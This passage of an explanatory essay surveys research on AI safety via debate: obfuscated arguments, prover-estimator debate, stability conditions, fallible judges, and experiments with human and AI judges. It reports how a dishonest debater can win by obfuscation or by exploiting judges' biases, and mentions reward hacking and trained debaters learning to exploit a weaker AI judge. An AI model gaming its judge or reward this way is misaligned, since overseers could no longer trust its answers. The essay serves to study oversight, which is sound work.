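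People disagree with one another, so a second version lets the oracle's answer to a question vary at random. Alice might claim that three quarters of people would call a certain study flawed. If Bob disputes this, the judge polls people and compares the result with her figure. The method works only if small errors in these probabilities cannot add up to a large error in the final result. A constant K measures how far they can add up, and the number of questions put to people grows with K² but not with the length of the task. Even so, if K is 1, the published protocol polls people about 20 million times on the disputed step, because it has to detect an error of 1 in 600.

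Another drawback is that Alice must write out an argument that a person could, in principle, check from beginning to end. For a large piece of software, she would have to explain how and why every part works before Bob had objected to anything.

### Obfuscated arguments

The prime-counting debate avoids this work because Alice expands only the part that Bob challenges. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes a serious problem with debates of this kind, which they encountered in practice debates between people. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into hard ones.

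Suppose N is the product of two secret 300-digit primes, and Alice claims in a debate with Bob that N is prime. A quick test shows that it is not, so Bob knows she is lying. Alice divides the numbers between 1 and N into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of N. At least one of these claims is false, but to find out which, Bob would have to factor N, which RSA encryption relies on nobody being able to do. He picks a range at random, she divides it again, and they repeat this until one number is left. That number is almost certainly not a factor, so Alice wins even though both debaters know she is wrong.

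The 2018 theorem still holds because it assumes Bob has enough computing power to factor N. Without that power, he loses. The judge cannot fix this by ruling against arguments like Alice's, because an honest debater could make the same argument about a number that really is prime.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task from finding the false claim to estimating the probability that each claim is true. Alice then picks a claim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, she gains in proportion to the size of his error.

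Suppose one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each claim a probability of 0.9. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate will be only 0.1 too low. If she hides a false claim among ten more in the next round, his error shrinks to about 0.01. She gains very little, and Bob does not have to factor anything.

The theorem states that, whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob can find estimates that she cannot distinguish from the truth on average, using not much more computation than she does. It guarantees this only if she makes few claims at a time, because the bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for q claims, which is about a billion for ten claims.

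Bob could also use low estimates to defeat a true argument, so an honest Alice needs an argument that survives some doubt about each claim. The condition is called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong,

Pr[the conclusion changes] ≤ ρ × ε.

Suppose the question is whether most of 99 studies support a drug, and 66 do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, which makes ρ just under 4. If only 50 of the 99 support the drug, one mistake is enough and ρ is 50. If an argument needs all 99 of its claims to be true, ρ is 99.

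Alice may lose with a true argument if it is unstable, but instability does not help her win with a false one. An early version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which caused an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects this by considering each claim's probability separately.

The three researchers who found the error have since published a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice states which of her claims are true, and she loses at once if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise Bob picks a claim at random, using probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument. If Alice is lying about the drug, at least 17 of the 66 studies she relies on do not support it, so Bob has a better than one in four chance of picking one of those 17 or more.

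If the argument has five levels like this, Bob ends at a false claim with probability at least 1/4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. Running the debate about 4,700 times catches Alice with 99 per cent probability. Checking every claim at the lowest level would take 99⁵ questions, about 9.5 billion. Bob does not need to know which claims are false, and the guarantee holds for each question rather than on average.

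Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that can only query human judgement can do much better. For five levels with ρ equal to 4, any such method that is right 90 per cent of the time needs about 820 queries, counting both Bob's and the judge's. A method that used known structure in human judgement might need fewer, but they think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement.

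### A judge who makes mistakes

If the judge is consistent but sometimes wrong, the theorems remain true as conditional statements, but their conclusions describe what follows from the judge's answers, which may not be the truth. Suppose the judge believes that 91 is prime, although it is 7 × 13. There are 31 primes below 128, and Alice claims there are 32. Bob correctly challenges the half with the wrong count each time, and after seven rounds they reach 91, where the judge rules for Alice.

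The judge was wrong about one number in 128, which would rarely matter if the questions came up at random. But Alice decides where to put her lie, so a judge's average error rate is a poor predictor of how well the judge will do against a debater who knows the judge's mistakes.

Random errors are easier to deal with, but they can still hide a lie. In the five-level example, a liar might lose only about 4.6 of the 4,700 debates. If the judge wrongly rules against an honest Alice once in every 1,000 debates, she loses about 4.7 of the 4,700, so the results do not show which Alice is honest. Asking three people to judge each debate would solve this if their errors were independent, because the majority would be wrong only about three times in a million.

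Asking more people does not help if they share a misconception. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate could work with an oracle that is wrong about a limited set of questions. The stability condition limits how much depends on any one of Alice's claims, but the judge must still answer the final question, so the condition does not resolve the problem.

An oracle's answer depends only on the question. Modelling human judgement as an oracle with random answers allows people to disagree, but it assumes that each answer has a fixed probability and is independent of the others. If a person's answer changes with the wording or with who spoke last, the debaters have no fixed probability to predict and can win through presentation as well as evidence.

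### Experiments with human and model judges

The first debate experiment was unusually close to the oracle model. Irving and colleagues had two programs argue about which handwritten digit an image showed. The programs revealed single pixels to an image classifier, which acted as judge. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. The programs could choose which pixels to reveal but could not falsify them, whereas debaters who use language can mislead.

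Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In some debates, one side presented its case in a way designed to exploit a common bias. This moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers slanted the right side's case as often as the wrong side's. They kept only slanted debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. The study was too small to establish an effect for any one of the four kinds of slant.

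*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied 507 human judges and several AI models. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about a little-known scientific or technical subject and another argued for a false one, with three turns each of up to 100 words. By design, about half of the human judges began with a false general belief about the subject. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single AI argued for one answer, which might be wrong, and the judge could question the AI.

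| Judge and method | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41.3 | 57.6 | Yes |
| Group of people, debate then majority vote | 43.1 | 62.5 | Yes |
| Group of people, debate then vote weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 | Yes |
| One person, consultancy | 51.25 | 48.75 | No |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.85 | 90.4 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.26 | 78.95 | No |
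| Gemma-3-4B (a small open model), debate | 72.3 | 47.5 | Yes |

Debate clearly helped people, but a judge who is right 57.6 per cent of the time is much closer to a coin toss than to an oracle. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy. Judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct 75 per cent of the time, but they made up only about a quarter of the total.

An earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also found that debate helped, raising accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. Consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4 to 55.9 per cent among judges who began with mainstream views. Results for AI judges have been less encouraging. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that debate does not significantly improve on asking a weak AI judge directly when the debaters have no information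 that the judge lacks.

These figures do not measure the error rate that the theorems depend on. Carro and colleagues' judges read up to 600 words and decided the whole question, while the judge in the theorems answers one small question at the end of a long series of challenges. People might be much more reliable on such small questions, but testing this would require debaters who look for the questions people get wrong.

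The experiments bear on whether several judges make independent errors. Carro and colleagues had a panel of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss each debate. A copy that alone held the right answer abandoned it 25.8 per cent of the time, while one that alone held the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7 per cent of the time. Discussion favoured the right answer when the three judges were drawn at random from several different models: lone judges then abandoned a right answer 18.7 per cent of the time and corrected a wrong one 25.8 per cent of the time.

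Training adds a further difficulty because it rewards a system for whatever wins the judge's approval. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) finds that training with debate produces less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI judge's verdicts. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly. The judge has instructions to ignore persuasive language and to reject a solution that cites an advanced result without proving it, since the debater might have invented the result. Carro and colleagues describe another training experiment in which debate with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

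A judge's accuracy can also depend on who is arguing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four ways of supervising AI. Debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. In the doubly-efficient theorem, even a liar with unlimited computing power gains nothing, because the oracle gives the same answers whoever is arguing.
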